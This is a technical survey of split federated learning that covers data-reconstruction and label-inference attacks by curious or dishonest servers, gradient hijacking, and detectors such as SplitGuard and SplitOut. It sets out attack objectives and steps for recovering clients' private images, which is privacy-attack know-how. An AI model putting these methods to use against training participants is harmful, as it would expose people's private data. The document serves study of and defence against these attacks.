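# Security of split federated learning and of dynamic model partitioning

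## How split federated learning works and what each party sees

Split federated learning (SFL) lets many parties train one neural network together while each keeps its raw data. The parties, or clients, might be hospitals, phones or sensors. Each client runs the first few layers of the network on its own examples, and a server with more computing power runs the rest. At the end of every round, a server averages the clients' versions of the first layers. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020) created the method in *SplitFed* by combining two older ones, federated learning and split learning.

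In federated learning, every client downloads the whole model, trains it on local data and uploads the result. A server averages the uploads, giving more weight to clients with more examples. Raw data stays with the clients, but each client needs a machine that can train the full network, and each ends up with a copy of it. Split learning divides the network between the client and the server. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for hospitals in which each hospital computes the layers up to a chosen *cut layer*, sends that layer's output to a server, and gets back only what it needs to adjust its own layers. Clients take turns, so when there are many of them, most of the machines sit idle. Split federated learning (SFL) also divides the network but lets all clients work at once. In Thapa and colleagues' timings, it ran four to six times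 faster than split learning, and about as fast as federated learning or slightly faster.

Splitting the model can greatly reduce how much of it the client holds and computes. *ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2022) reports figures for VGG-11, an eleven-layer image classifier, cut after the second layer. The client holds 76,000 of the network's 9.8 million weights (under 1%) and does 20.9 million floating-point operations, about 14% of the 153.7 million required in federated learning.

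### One training round

The client-side model *g* consists of the layers up to the cut, and the server-side model *h* consists of the layers after it, so the full network computes *h*(*g*(*x*)) for an input *x*. Client *k* holds *n_k* of the *n* training examples, each with a label *y*. A round goes as follows.

1. Every client starts from the same *g*. It takes a batch of its examples and computes *z* = *g*(*x*) for each of them. The literature calls *z* the *smashed data*.
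2. The client sends *z* and the true labels *y* to the *main server*.
3. The main server finishes the forward pass, gets the prediction *h*(*z*), and computes the loss *L*, a number that grows with the gap between the prediction and *y*.
4. The main server runs backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus worked from the last layer towards the first. This gives the gradient of *L* for the weights of *h*, which the server uses to update *h*. It also gives ∂*L*/∂*z*, the direction in which each number in the smashed data would have to move to change the loss.
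5. The main server sends ∂*L*/∂*z* to the client, and nothing else.
6. The client carries the chain rule on through its own layers, from ∂*L*/∂*z* to the weights of *g*, and updates them. Client and server repeat steps 1 to 6 until the client has gone through its data.
7. Each client sends its version *g_k* to the *fed server*, which computes the weighted average *g* = Σ (*n_k*/*n*) *g_k* and sends it to everyone for the next round.

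In step 5, the client has neither *h* nor the loss, so it cannot recompute ∂*L*/∂*z* and applies whatever gradient it receives. Some variants avoid this dependence. In *Split Federated Learning Architectures for High-Accuracy and Low-Delay Model Training* (2026), for instance, clients train their layers on a loss that they compute locally.

Thapa and colleagues proposed two versions of the protocol, which differ only in how the main server trains *h*. In SFL-V1, the server keeps one copy of *h* per client, trains the copies in parallel and averages them at the end of the round. In SFL-V2, the server keeps a single *h* and updates it client by client, in random order, after every forward and backward pass.

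SFL-V1 has the same update rule as federated learning, as *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2023) notes, but it spreads the computation over more machines, which changes who holds which values during training. SFL-V2 behaves differently when clients' data differ in distribution (*non-IID data*), though *Convergence Analysis of Split Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2024) reports similar accuracy for both versions unless the differences are extreme. Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning*. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 32x32 colour photographs in ten classes, with a different class dominating each client's data. SFL-V2 reached 43% accuracy, compared with 54% for SFL-V1 and 80% for SFL-V2 on evenly mixed data. SFL-V2's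 single *h* did best on the classes of the clients the server had processed last, and partly forgot the others.

This matters for security too, though that is an inference from the protocol, not a measurement. In SFL-V2, one client's batch changes the shared *h* before the server processes the next client. In SFL-V1, it changes only that client's copy of *h*, and averaging then scales the change by the client's share of the data. A result about malicious clients in one version therefore may not hold in the other.

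### Keeping the labels at home, and moving the cut

Step 2 gives the server the labels, which for a hospital may be diagnoses, even though the protocol is meant to protect patients. Vepakomma and colleagues proposed the *U-shaped* configuration to avoid this, and Thapa and colleagues apply it to SFL. The client keeps the last layers, *f*, as well as the first. It sends *z* = *g*(*x*), the server returns *u* = *h*(*z*), and the client computes the prediction *f*(*u*) and compares it with *y* locally. In the backward pass, the client sends ∂*L*/∂*u* and the server returns ∂*L*/∂*z*.

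U-shaped SFL keeps the labels on the client. The client still sends the same smashed data to the server, so U-shaped SFL does not by itself make the inputs more private. It also requires an extra exchange per batch, in which the server receives ∂*L*/∂*u*, which the client computed from the label. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of attacks that recover labels from gradients, so the server may still be able to infer the labels.

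Everything so far assumes one cut for all clients. *Dynamic partitioning* means choosing the cut separately for each client, changing it between rounds, or both. *DynSL* (2026) cites some systems that fix each client's cut before training and others that choose it again every round. These systems vary the cut because clients have unequal hardware. The averaging step needs every participant's result, so a common cut either overloads the weakest device or underuses the strongest. *Could Model Partitioning Make Federated Learning More Sustainable?* (2026) points out that the best place to cut depends on the network links as well as the devices.

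### Who sees what

The table lists what each party holds or receives during training, assuming everyone follows the protocol and the two SFL servers do not share information.

| Party | Weights | Activations per example | Labels | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning: server | Whole model, and each client's trained version | None | None | Each client's combined update to the whole model |
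| Federated learning: client | Whole model | Its own | Its own | Its own, for the whole model |
| Split learning: server | *h* | Every client's, one client at a time | All, unless U-shaped | For *h* and for every *z* |
| Split learning: client | *g*, as the previous client left it | Its own | Its own | For its own *z* and for *g* |
| SFL: main server | *h* | Every client's, in parallel | All, unless U-shaped | For *h* and for every *z* |
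| SFL: fed server | Each client's *g_k*, and their average | None | None | Each client's combined update to *g* |
| SFL: client | Averaged *g* | Its own | Its own | For its own *z* and for *g* |

In federated learning, the server receives one upload per client per round, and that upload mixes together everything the client trained on. The main server in SFL receives a separate activation map for every example. Thapa and colleagues' main experiments used five clients and 200 rounds, with one pass over the data in each round. With that setup on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a federated learning server would collect 1,000 uploads. The SFL main server would collect ten million activation maps, 200 for each image, each computed with slightly different weights.

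Federated learning is not safe either. Shabbir and colleagues stress that an attacker can also reconstruct inputs from federated gradients, and they treat the exposure as a general problem of collaborative training. *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (2026) says only that the risks in split learning "can be more direct", which seems about right. However, SFL can be expected to be harder to protect because of its structure. Federated learning can use secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that let the server see the sum of the uploads but not the individual ones. The fed server could do the same with the *g_k*, but the main server could not, because it has to run *h* on the smashed data *z* from each example separately.

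SFL protects the model's owner better than federated learning does. A federated learning client receives the complete model every round, whereas an SFL client never holds *h* and learns about it only through ∂*L*/∂*z* on its own examples. The SFL client can influence the weights of *h* only through the smashed data and labels it sends. The usual final step is to join *g* and *h* into one full-size model, and if the operator then gives that model to the clients, *h* is secret only during training.

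### Smashed data can be larger than the input

Smashed data can contain more values than the original input, although the name suggests that the data has been compressed and has lost detail. A 32x32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. When Li and colleagues cut VGG-11 after its second layer, the smashed data for such an image has 128 × 8 × 8 = 8,192 values, 2.7 times as many. Early convolutional layers reduce the image's height and width but add channels, each a separate map of where some simple pattern occurs. At this cut, the added channels increase the number of values by more than the smaller height and width reduce it.

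The count rules out the simplest reason for thinking that the image is safe, which is that the message is too small to hold it. But a layer can output many numbers and still lose information, for example by setting all negative values to zero, so the image may not be recoverable. Whether an attacker can invert *g* has to be tested by experiment.

Thapa and colleagues calculate that each client transfers 2|*W*| values per round in federated learning, where |*W*| is the number of weights in the model. In SFL, each client transfers 2(*p*/*K*)*q* + 2*β*|*W*| values, where *K* clients share *p* examples equally, *q* is the size of the smashed data for one example and *β* is the client's share of the weights. The first term has a factor of 2 because the client sends the smashed data *z* and receives the gradient ∂*L*/∂*z*, which is the same size. For Li and colleagues' VGG-11 with 50,000 images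 and five clients, these formulas give about 164 million values per client per round in SFL, against 19.6 million in federated learning. With 100 clients, the SFL figure falls to about 8.3 million, less than half the federated figure. The two methods transfer the same amount at about 1,200 images per client. Splitting the model therefore always reduces the client's computation, but it reduces communication only when each client has little data relative to the size of the model.

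### The attackers

Thapa and colleagues assumed that both servers are *honest-but-curious*, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can, and that they do not collude. They argued that the main server would have to infer all the weights of *g* before it could recover any data, and that this is highly unlikely if the client-side model has fully connected layers with enough nodes. They acknowledged that the risk can be high if the client-side model is small. Their own experiments cut the networks at the second, third or fourth layer, as one would expect with weak client devices, so the typical client-side model is closer to the small, risky kind than to the kind they considered safer.

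Li and colleagues do not assume that *g* is secret. Their server also does the averaging, so it has the weights. They add that it could also enrol as a client with some data of its own, which is hard to prevent. Thapa and colleagues would let the main server do the fed server's job if the averaging runs on encrypted updates, which would hide each client's individual *g_k*. However, every client still has to receive the averaged *g* in usable form, and any one of them could pass it to the server.

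The literature describes attacks by four kinds of attacker. The *passive server* follows the protocol and keeps everything it receives. Papers differ in what else they assume it knows or has, which matters when comparing their results. Li and colleagues assume a strong attacker that knows the weights of *g* and the details of any defence, and has a set of images similar to the clients' private ones.

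An *active server* also departs from the protocol, most simply by returning something other than the true ∂*L*/∂*z* in step 5. Li and colleagues exclude this attacker, arguing that it "can neutralize any possible defense", so the protection they report for *ResSFL* applies only to passive servers.

The *malicious client* controls its own examples and labels, the smashed data it sends and the *g_k* it uploads. It may want to damage the model, plant hidden behaviour in it or copy *h*. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, observe that the server never sees raw data and so cannot independently check whether a client's labels are correct. The server also cannot check *z*, because it does not have the input *z* should have been computed from. Several malicious clients may also coordinate.

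*Colluding servers* are a main server and a fed server that pool what they hold. They can match each client's *g_k* with that client's smashed data, so the attacker has that client's own weights, whereas a main server alone would have at most the average. If one company runs both servers and the averaging is unencrypted, it has all of this from the first round without any break-in or conspiracy.

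## Recovering clients' data from smashed data

A passive server tries to recover *x* from the smashed data *z* = *g*(*x*). If it had the weights of *g*, it could search for an image that produces the same *z*. If it had enough images paired with their smashed data, it could train a second network to turn smashed data back into images. The main server normally has neither, and it cannot run the client's layers on images of its own choosing. The known attacks work around these limits, and differ mostly in what information the server needs beforehand.

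Most of the papers score a reconstruction by its *mean squared error* (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy, usually with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perfect copy scores 0. On CIFAR-10, a plain mid-grey square scores about 0.064, which follows from the average and spread of the dataset's pixel values. An attack with an error near 0.064 therefore scores no better than a blank image. MSE is crude, though, because a copy with the right outlines but the wrong brightness can also score badly.

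### Inverse networks

An *inverse network* *r* takes smashed data as input and outputs an image. *Guarding the Middle* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated split learning, describes how a server trains one. The server collects *m* images *x′* that resemble the clients' images, passes them through the client-side model, and adjusts the weights of *r* to minimise

(1/*m*) Σ ‖*r*(*g*(*x′*)) − *x′*‖²

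It then feeds the clients' smashed data to *r*, and each output *r*(*z*) is a guess at a private image.

*Guarding the Middle* assumes that the server knows the architecture of *g* and has a similar dataset, but computing *g*(*x′*) also requires the weights of *g*. Li and colleagues' attacker has them. A server without the weights needs a substitute for *g* or a supply of genuine pairs.

In *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), which tests SFL on medical image segmentation, the attacker saves smashed data from the first round and trains a reconstruction network with the clients' matching original images as targets. A server would not normally have those images, so this is a sensible way to stress-test a defence but a poor estimate of what a typical server could recover.

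### Guessing the image and the weights together

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) showed that a server could attempt the inversion without any images. The server knows the architecture of *g* but not its weights. It creates a randomly initialised copy *ĝ* and a starting image *x̂*, then alternates between two steps until the results settle.

1. It holds the weights of *ĝ* fixed and changes *x̂* by gradient descent to reduce MSE(*ĝ*(*x̂*), *z*) + *λ*TV(*x̂*).
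2. It holds *x̂* fixed and changes the weights of *ĝ* to reduce MSE(*ĝ*(*x̂*), *z*).

Total variation (TV) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it steers the search towards smooth images rather than noisy ones. Erdoğan and colleagues found that changing the image and the weights in a single step often gave poor results. Inverting one image took between one and five minutes on a personal computer.

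UnSplit attacked small convolutional networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, cutting them after each of the first six layers in turn. Averaged over the six cuts, the error was 0.084 on MNIST, 0.149 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.083 on CIFAR-10. The errors were only slightly higher against an untrained client-side model (0.097, 0.189 and 0.089), so clients cannot assume the first rounds are safe. On CIFAR-10, the shallowest cut gave the lowest error, 0.051. If these pixels also run from 0 to 1, that is the only CIFAR-10 cut where UnSplit's error was clearly lower than a grey square's.

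UnSplit did no better against a more standard network. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, ran it on ResNet-20, a twenty-layer image classifier, at four deeper cuts. The error stayed between 0.066 and 0.068, and the images were unrecognisable. They point out that an *x̂* and a *ĝ* can reproduce *z* without *x̂* being the original. For example, reversing the sign of the first layer's weights and adjusting its bias makes a photographic negative produce the same output as the original photograph, apart from effects at the edges of the image. The server cannot tell from *z* alone which image is the original. The search also took 70 minutes or more for a single training batch.

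### Building a substitute client

Later attacks assume the server has some images of its own and uses them to train a substitute *ĝ* for the client-side model. If *ĝ* behaves like *g*, the server can train the inverse network on *ĝ*(*x′*) and apply it to the real smashed data. Getting *ĝ* to agree with *g* is the hard part, because the server never gets *g*'s output for a known image.

*PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) uses the server-side model *h* to guide the training of a substitute *ĝ* for the client-side model *g*. Training fits *h* to the outputs of *g*, so a substitute that works well with *h* should produce similar outputs. This *pseudo-client attack* needs labelled examples of the same task, equal in number to 0.1% to 5% of the private training set, but no knowledge of how the client-side model is built. The server passes its own examples through *ĝ* and then *h*, computes the loss,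 and updates only *ĝ*. It does this throughout training, because *ĝ* learns more from the successive versions of *h* than from the final version.

The server also ends up with a complete working model. On CIFAR-10, *ĝ* joined to *h* was less accurate than the real model by 2.1 percentage points with one client layer and 4.8 points with two. However, a substitute can classify well without encoding images the way *g* does. In Zhu and colleagues' basic version of the same attack, *ĝ* and *h* together reached about the same training loss as the real model, but an inverse network trained on *ĝ* still failed on the clients' smashed data.

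The *feature-oriented reconstruction attack* (FORA), which *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) introduced, compares the smashed data directly. The server needs only unlabelled images from the same domain. It trains *ĝ* alongside the real client, with two terms in the loss. The first comes from a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell *g*(*x*) from *ĝ*(*x′*), while *ĝ* learns to fool it. The second is the multi-kernel maximum mean discrepancy,

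‖*φ*(*ĝ*(*x′*)) − *φ*(*g*(*x*))‖

where *φ* uses a weighted set of kernel functions to map both batches of smashed data into a shared space, and the norm measures how far apart they are there. Neither term requires *x* and *x′* to show the same thing. The private and public batches only have to look alike statistically once they have passed through their encoders. After training, the server fits an inverse network to *ĝ* and applies it to the smashed data it saved from the final iteration.

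*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports image quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic form of MSE in which higher is better. The MSE values in parentheses are approximate conversions. The CIFAR-10 test used MobileNet, a compact network, and 5,000 public images from a related collection, CINIC-10. With the cut at the second split point, FORA reached 22.2 decibels (0.006). PCAT, which had 5% of the private data, reached 17.3 (0.019), and UnSplit reached 10.5 (0.09). FORA also failed at the fourth split point, with 10.5 decibels.

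The choice of public images mattered much more for faces than for CIFAR-10. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, FORA scored 17.1 decibels at the second split point when the server used a different face collection, and 21.6 when it used other images from CelebA. For CIFAR-10, the scores were 22.2 and 22.8. The number of public images mattered less. With 1,000 for CIFAR-10, the reconstructions lost only a little quality.

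Zhu and colleagues combine PCAT's use of *h* with a discriminator like FORA's in an attack called *simulator decoding with adversarial regularization* (SDAR). They train the substitute to minimise

*L*(*h*(*ĝ*(*x′*)), *y′*) + *λ*₁ BCE(*d*₁(*ĝ*(*x′*)), 1)

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the server's labelled examples, with *h* held fixed. In the second term, the discriminator *d*₁ judges whether smashed data came from the real client. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, and here it falls as *d*₁ mistakes the substitute's output for the client's. The inverse network has a similar objective:

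‖*r*(*ĝ*(*x′*)) − *x′*‖² + *λ*₂ BCE(*d*₂(*r*(*z*)), 1)

A second discriminator, *d*₂, compares the images that *r* produces from the clients' smashed data with real images from the server's collection. This lets the server train *r* on the smashed data without having the clients' original images. In the basic protocol, the server also has the clients' labels, which it gives to *r* and both discriminators.

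The table gives the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20. At split level 4 the client holds four of the network's nine residual blocks, and at level 7 it holds seven, which contain 15 of the 20 layers and 46% of the weights. The server knew the architecture of *g* in these tests, and for PCAT and SDAR it had as many images as the client.

| Attack | Images the server uses | MSE, level 4 | MSE, level 7 | MSE, level 7, U-shaped |
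|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | None | 0.067 | 0.066 | Not reported |
| PCAT | Labelled, same task | 0.024 | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| SDAR | Labelled, same task | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.025 |

An MSE of 0.021 means a typical pixel is off by about 15% of the full range, which leaves the picture recognisable. The result does not depend heavily on the generous assumptions. SDAR's error at level 7 rose from 0.021 to 0.030 with a collection 5% the size of the client's, and to 0.026 with a differently built substitute. Most of SDAR's improvement over PCAT comes from *d*₁, the discriminator on smashed data. Removing it raised the error to 0.058, about the same as PCAT's, while removing *d*₂ raised it only to 0.023.

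SDAR needs labelled images whose classes are among the client's own. Removing ten of CIFAR-100's hundred classes from the server's collection raised the error from 0.022 to 0.033. It is hard to say whether SDAR or FORA is the stronger attack, because neither paper tests the other's method and the two papers use different networks, cuts and public images.

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists two newer passive attacks: an improved version of PCAT, and MAERA, which starts only after training has converged. *LightSplit* (2026) treats passive reconstruction as the main practical threat, on the grounds that clients can detect a server that tampers with their gradients. Zhu and colleagues note that every attack they reviewed needs either data similar to the clients' or some knowledge of the client-side model, and leave open whether a server with neither could succeed.

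### Inferring labels in the U-shaped version

In U-shaped SFL, the server can try to infer a label from the gradient that the client sends back, or build a substitute for the client's last layers, *f*, and use it to classify the client's examples.

Erdoğan and colleagues inferred the label from the gradient when *f* is a single layer and the gradient comes from a single example. The server creates a copy of that layer with random weights, computes the gradient that each possible label would give, and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the one it received. This identified every label correctly in their tests, but the attack depends on *f* having only one layer. On MNIST with the small network LeNet-5, Gao and Zhang measured 9.1% accuracy for UnSplit, which is no better than guessing among ten digits, and 96.6% for PCAT with a substitute for the client's last layers.

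SDAR also trains a substitute, *f̂*, on the server's labelled images. Because *f̂* tends to memorise those images, the server replaces some of their labels with random ones, with a probability of 0.2 in the CIFAR-10 tests on ResNet-20. The server can then predict any private example's label by computing *f̂*(*h*(*z*)). Zhu and colleagues found that the predicted label was correct for over 98% of private CIFAR-10 examples at every cut they tried. Without the random labels, accuracy dropped sharply, in the worst case almost to zero. PCAT's accuracy was only 15% at level 7.

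SDAR's success rate at inferring labels falls as the number of classes grows. At level 7, it inferred 74% of the labels on CIFAR-100 and 37% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, so guessing would get only 0.5% right. Many sensitive labels, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, have only two values. The task is easier still in fine-tuning, where the server may already have nearly the same pre-trained model as the clients (*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

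U-shaped training did little to protect the images either. SDAR's error at level 7 rose only from 0.021 to 0.025. FORA uses neither *h* nor the labels, so by design it works equally well in the U-shaped version.

### Gradient inversion, the federated counterpart

A federated learning server receives no activations, so it has to work from the clients' updates. The standard method is *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, which dates from before most of the attacks on split learning. The server has all the model's weights *W*. It makes up an image *x′* and a label *y′*, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts both to minimise

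‖∇*_W* *L*(*x′*, *y′*) − ∇*_W* *L*(*x*, *y*)‖²

where ∇*_W* *L*(*x*, *y*) is the gradient from the client. When the two gradients match, *x′* should resemble *x*.

The formula describes an update from one example. A real upload pools many examples and training steps, so the server has to find a set of images whose combined effect matches the upload, and quite different sets may match it about equally well.

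The main server in SFL gets each example separately but does not know *g*. SDAR's results suggest that a server with suitable public images can largely make up for not knowing *g*. By contrast, the only way to undo the pooling is to search for a set of images that fits.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025) argues that SFL makes reconstruction easier than federated learning does, because the attacker gets both gradients and smashed data and can look for an image that fits both. This holds if one operator sees everything that the clients send, or if two operators collude, since the attacker then has everything that a federated server would have, plus the smashed data. It does not hold for the two-server protocol without collusion, in which clients send smashed data to the main server and updates to *g* to the fed server.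 The main server also handles the gradient ∂*L*/∂*z*, but it computed that gradient from *z*, *y* and *h*, so the gradient gives it no new information. The fed server has no smashed data, labels or server-side model with which to test a guess.

### What changes when clients train in parallel

The experiments on UnSplit, PCAT, FORA and SDAR all used sequential split learning, most of them with a single client. Erdoğan and colleagues argue that the number of clients does not matter, because the server trains with one client at a time and the clients pass a single set of weights from one to the next. Neither condition holds in SFL, where the clients train at the same time and their versions of *g* drift apart until the fed server averages them. How well the attacks would work against SFL therefore has to be inferred from the protocol.

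UnSplit should be unaffected, since it attacks the smashed data from a single example, which always comes from one set of weights. The other three attacks train a substitute over thousands of batches while *g* keeps changing. In SFL, the server could train one substitute for all the clients, which would miss the differences between them, or one per client, each of which would have fewer batches to learn from. SFL-V1 makes separate substitutes more attractive for PCAT and SDAR, because the server already keeps a copy of *h* for each client, trained with that client's version of *g*.

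Averaging also gives an attacking server more activation maps from the same encoder weights than sequential training does. Every client starts the round from the same *g*, so with 100 clients and batches of 128 images, the first batches give the server 12,800 activation maps from identical weights. In sequential split learning, the weights change after every batch, so the server gets at most 128 from each set of weights.

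In the closest test, Zhu and colleagues divided the classes of Tiny ImageNet among several clients, who took turns training one shared *g*. SDAR's error at level 7 was 0.030 with one client, 0.038 with two and 0.042 with ten. They suggest that the differences between clients slowed the models' convergence, which made the substitute worse, and that the server could compensate by collecting separate public images for each client. Because the clients shared *g*, their weights could not drift apart within a round, so the test measures only the effect of unequal data.

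Li et al. and *DiffusedSplitFed* tested inverse networks on SFL itself, but their attackers had either the client-side weights or the original images. The direct evidence on SFL therefore concerns unusually well-informed attackers, while the evidence on less informed ones comes from sequential training.

### When the main server has the client-side weights

If the two servers collude, or one operator runs both, the main server has the client-side weights and doesn't need a substitute. It can run *g* on its own images and train an inverse network with the objective given above. If it has no images, it can carry out the first of UnSplit's two steps with the real weights instead of guessed ones.

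Erdoğan and colleagues provide some measurements of how much a server gains from having *g*. They compared UnSplit with attacks that Zecheng He and colleagues had developed in 2019 for networks split between two machines after training. The attack that was given the true weights of *g* recovered better images than UnSplit did. Erdoğan and colleagues also counted how many images of its own choosing a server would have to run through *g* to match UnSplit. It would need 12 on MNIST and 42 on CIFAR-10 with a one-layer client model, and 70 and 71 with four layers. A server that has *g* can run any number of images through it.

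The weights do not fit every batch exactly, because the client updates its layers after each one. The averaged *g* is correct for the first batch of the round, and *g_k* is correct for the state after the last. In principle, the server could estimate the weights behind the second batch by reconstructing the first and using the gradients it had returned to work out the client's update. It could repeat this for later batches, but errors would build up.

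A single client can also help the server attack the others. *FedSEA-LLaMA* (2025) considers a client that shares its data with an honest-but-curious server, which then uses it to train an attack model. In SFL, the server can pair that client's real images with the smashed data it already holds and train an inverse network on these pairs. Since all clients start each round with the same weights, a network trained on pairs from the first batch should also work on the other clients' first batches.

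Even if encryption hides each *g_k*, any client can still pass on the average, which alone may be enough to expose most of the data. In the setup of Thapa and colleagues, with five clients and 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, each client has 10,000 images. If clients shuffle their data every round and use batches of 128, about 92% of a client's images will appear in the first batch of a round at least once. The server would receive the smashed data for each of those images, computed with weights that it knows exactly.

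## What a dishonest server can do with the gradients it returns

A client in SFL cannot check the gradient that the server returns in step 5 of the protocol, so an active server can use that gradient to train the client-side model for a task of the server's choosing. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) calls this *training-hijacking*. A server can use training-hijacking to read the clients' inputs or to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger.

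### Feature-space hijacking

The passive attacks FORA and SDAR train a substitute to imitate the client-side model. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) introduced *feature-space hijacking*, in which the server instead builds an encoder that it can already invert and trains the client-side model to imitate it. The server needs unlabelled images from the same domain as the clients' images, such as faces if the clients have faces, but it does not need to know the architecture of *g*, its weights or the task.

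The server trains an encoder *e*, a decoder *r* and a discriminator *D*, which outputs the probability that smashed data came from *e*. Each time a client sends a batch, the server does the following.

1. It passes public images *x′* through *e* and *r*, and updates both to reduce ‖*r*(*e*(*x′*)) − *x′*‖².
2. It updates *D* to reduce log(1 − *D*(*e*(*x′*))) + log *D*(*g*(*x*)), which falls as *D* gets better at telling the two sources apart.
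3. It computes *L_g* = log(1 − *D*(*g*(*x*))), which falls as *D* mistakes the client's output for the encoder's. It returns ∂*L_g*/∂*z* to the client instead of the true ∂*L*/∂*z*.

The client backpropagates the gradients through its own layers as usual. Over many batches, its smashed data come to resemble the output of *e*, and *r* can then turn them into images. Minimising the distance between *g*(*x*) and *e*(*x*) directly would work better, but the server does not have *x*. The discriminator only makes the two sets of outputs similar overall, so *g* may not encode a given image the way *e* would.

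In experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, the attack recovered accurate copies of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images within about 1,000 batches. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters in 1,623 classes, took about 2,000, and CelebA about 3,000. They tried four cuts, and a deeper cut slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error. Passive attacks generally become less effective as the cut gets deeper, so a deep cut offers much less protection against an active server than against a passive one.

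Photographs of varied objects are harder for the hijacker to reconstruct. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) scored the hijacker's images by structural similarity, where an identical copy scores 1. When nothing stopped the attack, the average score was 0.85 on MNIST, 0.68 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100.

The public images do not have to match the private ones closely. Pasquini and colleagues attacked private CelebA images using public images from UTKFace, whose faces span a much wider range of ages and ethnicities, and the error was almost the same as when the public images also came from CelebA. They also removed one digit at a time from the public MNIST images. The server could still reconstruct the missing digit with only slightly more error, except for zero, where the error rose more. A server that wants a single attribute can replace the decoder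 with a classifier for it. The classifier inferred the gender of the person in a private photograph with over 90% accuracy, in fewer batches than full reconstruction.

U-shaped SFL does not prevent the hijack. The server sends made-up values to the client's last layers, ignores the gradient that comes back, and still returns ∂*L_g*/∂*z*. It can also train a second network on the client's smashed data to produce values that lower the client's loss, so that training appears to be going well.

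### Checking the server with false labels

A client might try to detect a dishonest server by training a small classifier on its own smashed data, expecting poor accuracy if the server has hijacked *g*. Erdoğan and colleagues tried this with a server that trained on random labels. The client's classifier reached 91.5% on MNIST, compared with 92.1% under honest training, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly better under the dishonest server. The check failed because smashed data that preserve the image also preserve the information a classifier needs.

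SplitGuard relies on the hijacking server's loss *L_g* not containing the label *y*. The client occasionally sends a batch with randomised labels. An honest server then returns a gradient that pulls the model away from the real task, while a hijacking server returns the same kind of gradient as it does for correctly labelled batches. The client discards the updates from these fake batches but keeps the gradients to compare with those from regular batches.

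Let *F* be the gradients from fake batches and *R* those from regular ones, which the client divides at random into *R*₁ and *R*₂. Let *θ* be the angle between the sums of two sets of gradients, and *d* the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

*S* = [*θ*(*F*, *R*) *d*(*F*, *R*) − *θ*(*R*₁, *R*₂) *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)] / [*d*(*F*, *R*) + *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂) + *ε*]

where *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The comparison between *R*₁ and *R*₂ shows how much gradients differ by chance. A sigmoid function then turns *S* into a score between 0 and 1. With one batch in ten fake, average scores settled near 1 for an honest server and stayed below 0.8 for a hijacking one.

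The client still has to decide when to raise the alarm. Under the *fast* rule, it raises the alarm as soon as a score falls below 0.9 after a short initial period. Under the *voting* rule, it averages the scores in groups of five and waits until most of the averages are below 0.9. The table compares both rules with SplitOut, a later detector. Each figure comes from 100 runs of the first pass over the data, and all three methods detected every feature-space hijack.

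| Detector | False alarms, MNIST | False alarms, Fashion-MNIST | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-100 | Share of the pass before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, fast | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% | 2–12% |
| SplitGuard, voting | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 55–70% |
| SplitOut | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% | about 1% |

Randomising the labels makes little difference to a model that has not learned much, which causes the false alarms. Waiting reduces them but gives the server more time to recover the client's images. Under the fast rule, the server had recovered little more than noise when it was detected. Under the voting rule, its CIFAR images lacked the distinguishing features of the originals, but the simpler MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images were more accurate.

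SplitGuard also detected every run in which the server returned gradients of the average of the hijacking loss and the real loss. But a server that can recognise the fake batches can evade it. *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (2023) describes such an attack, SplitSpy, in which the server honestly trains a second model, uses it to spot falsely labelled examples, and returns honest-looking gradients for them. Erdoğan and colleagues had foreseen the problem and suggested randomising only a few labels per batch. With 4 of 64 labels changed, a model with 98% accuracy on MNIST would still score about 92% on a fake batch, making the batch harder for the server to recognise. Erdoğan and colleagues also recommend keeping the labels on the client.

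Later detectors send no fake batches, so the server has none to spot. *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* proposes Gradients Scrutinizer, which checks whether gradients for examples with the same label resemble each other more than gradients for examples with different labels. They do in honest training, but the difference disappears under a hijack. SplitOut has the client briefly train the whole network on about 1% of its data to collect examples of honest gradients. It then flags a returned gradient if the area around it is sparser than the areas around its nearest neighbours, and reports an attack when it has flagged most of the last ten. It detected SplitSpy in every run, and at least 98% of the attacks that mixed the hijacking loss with the real one.

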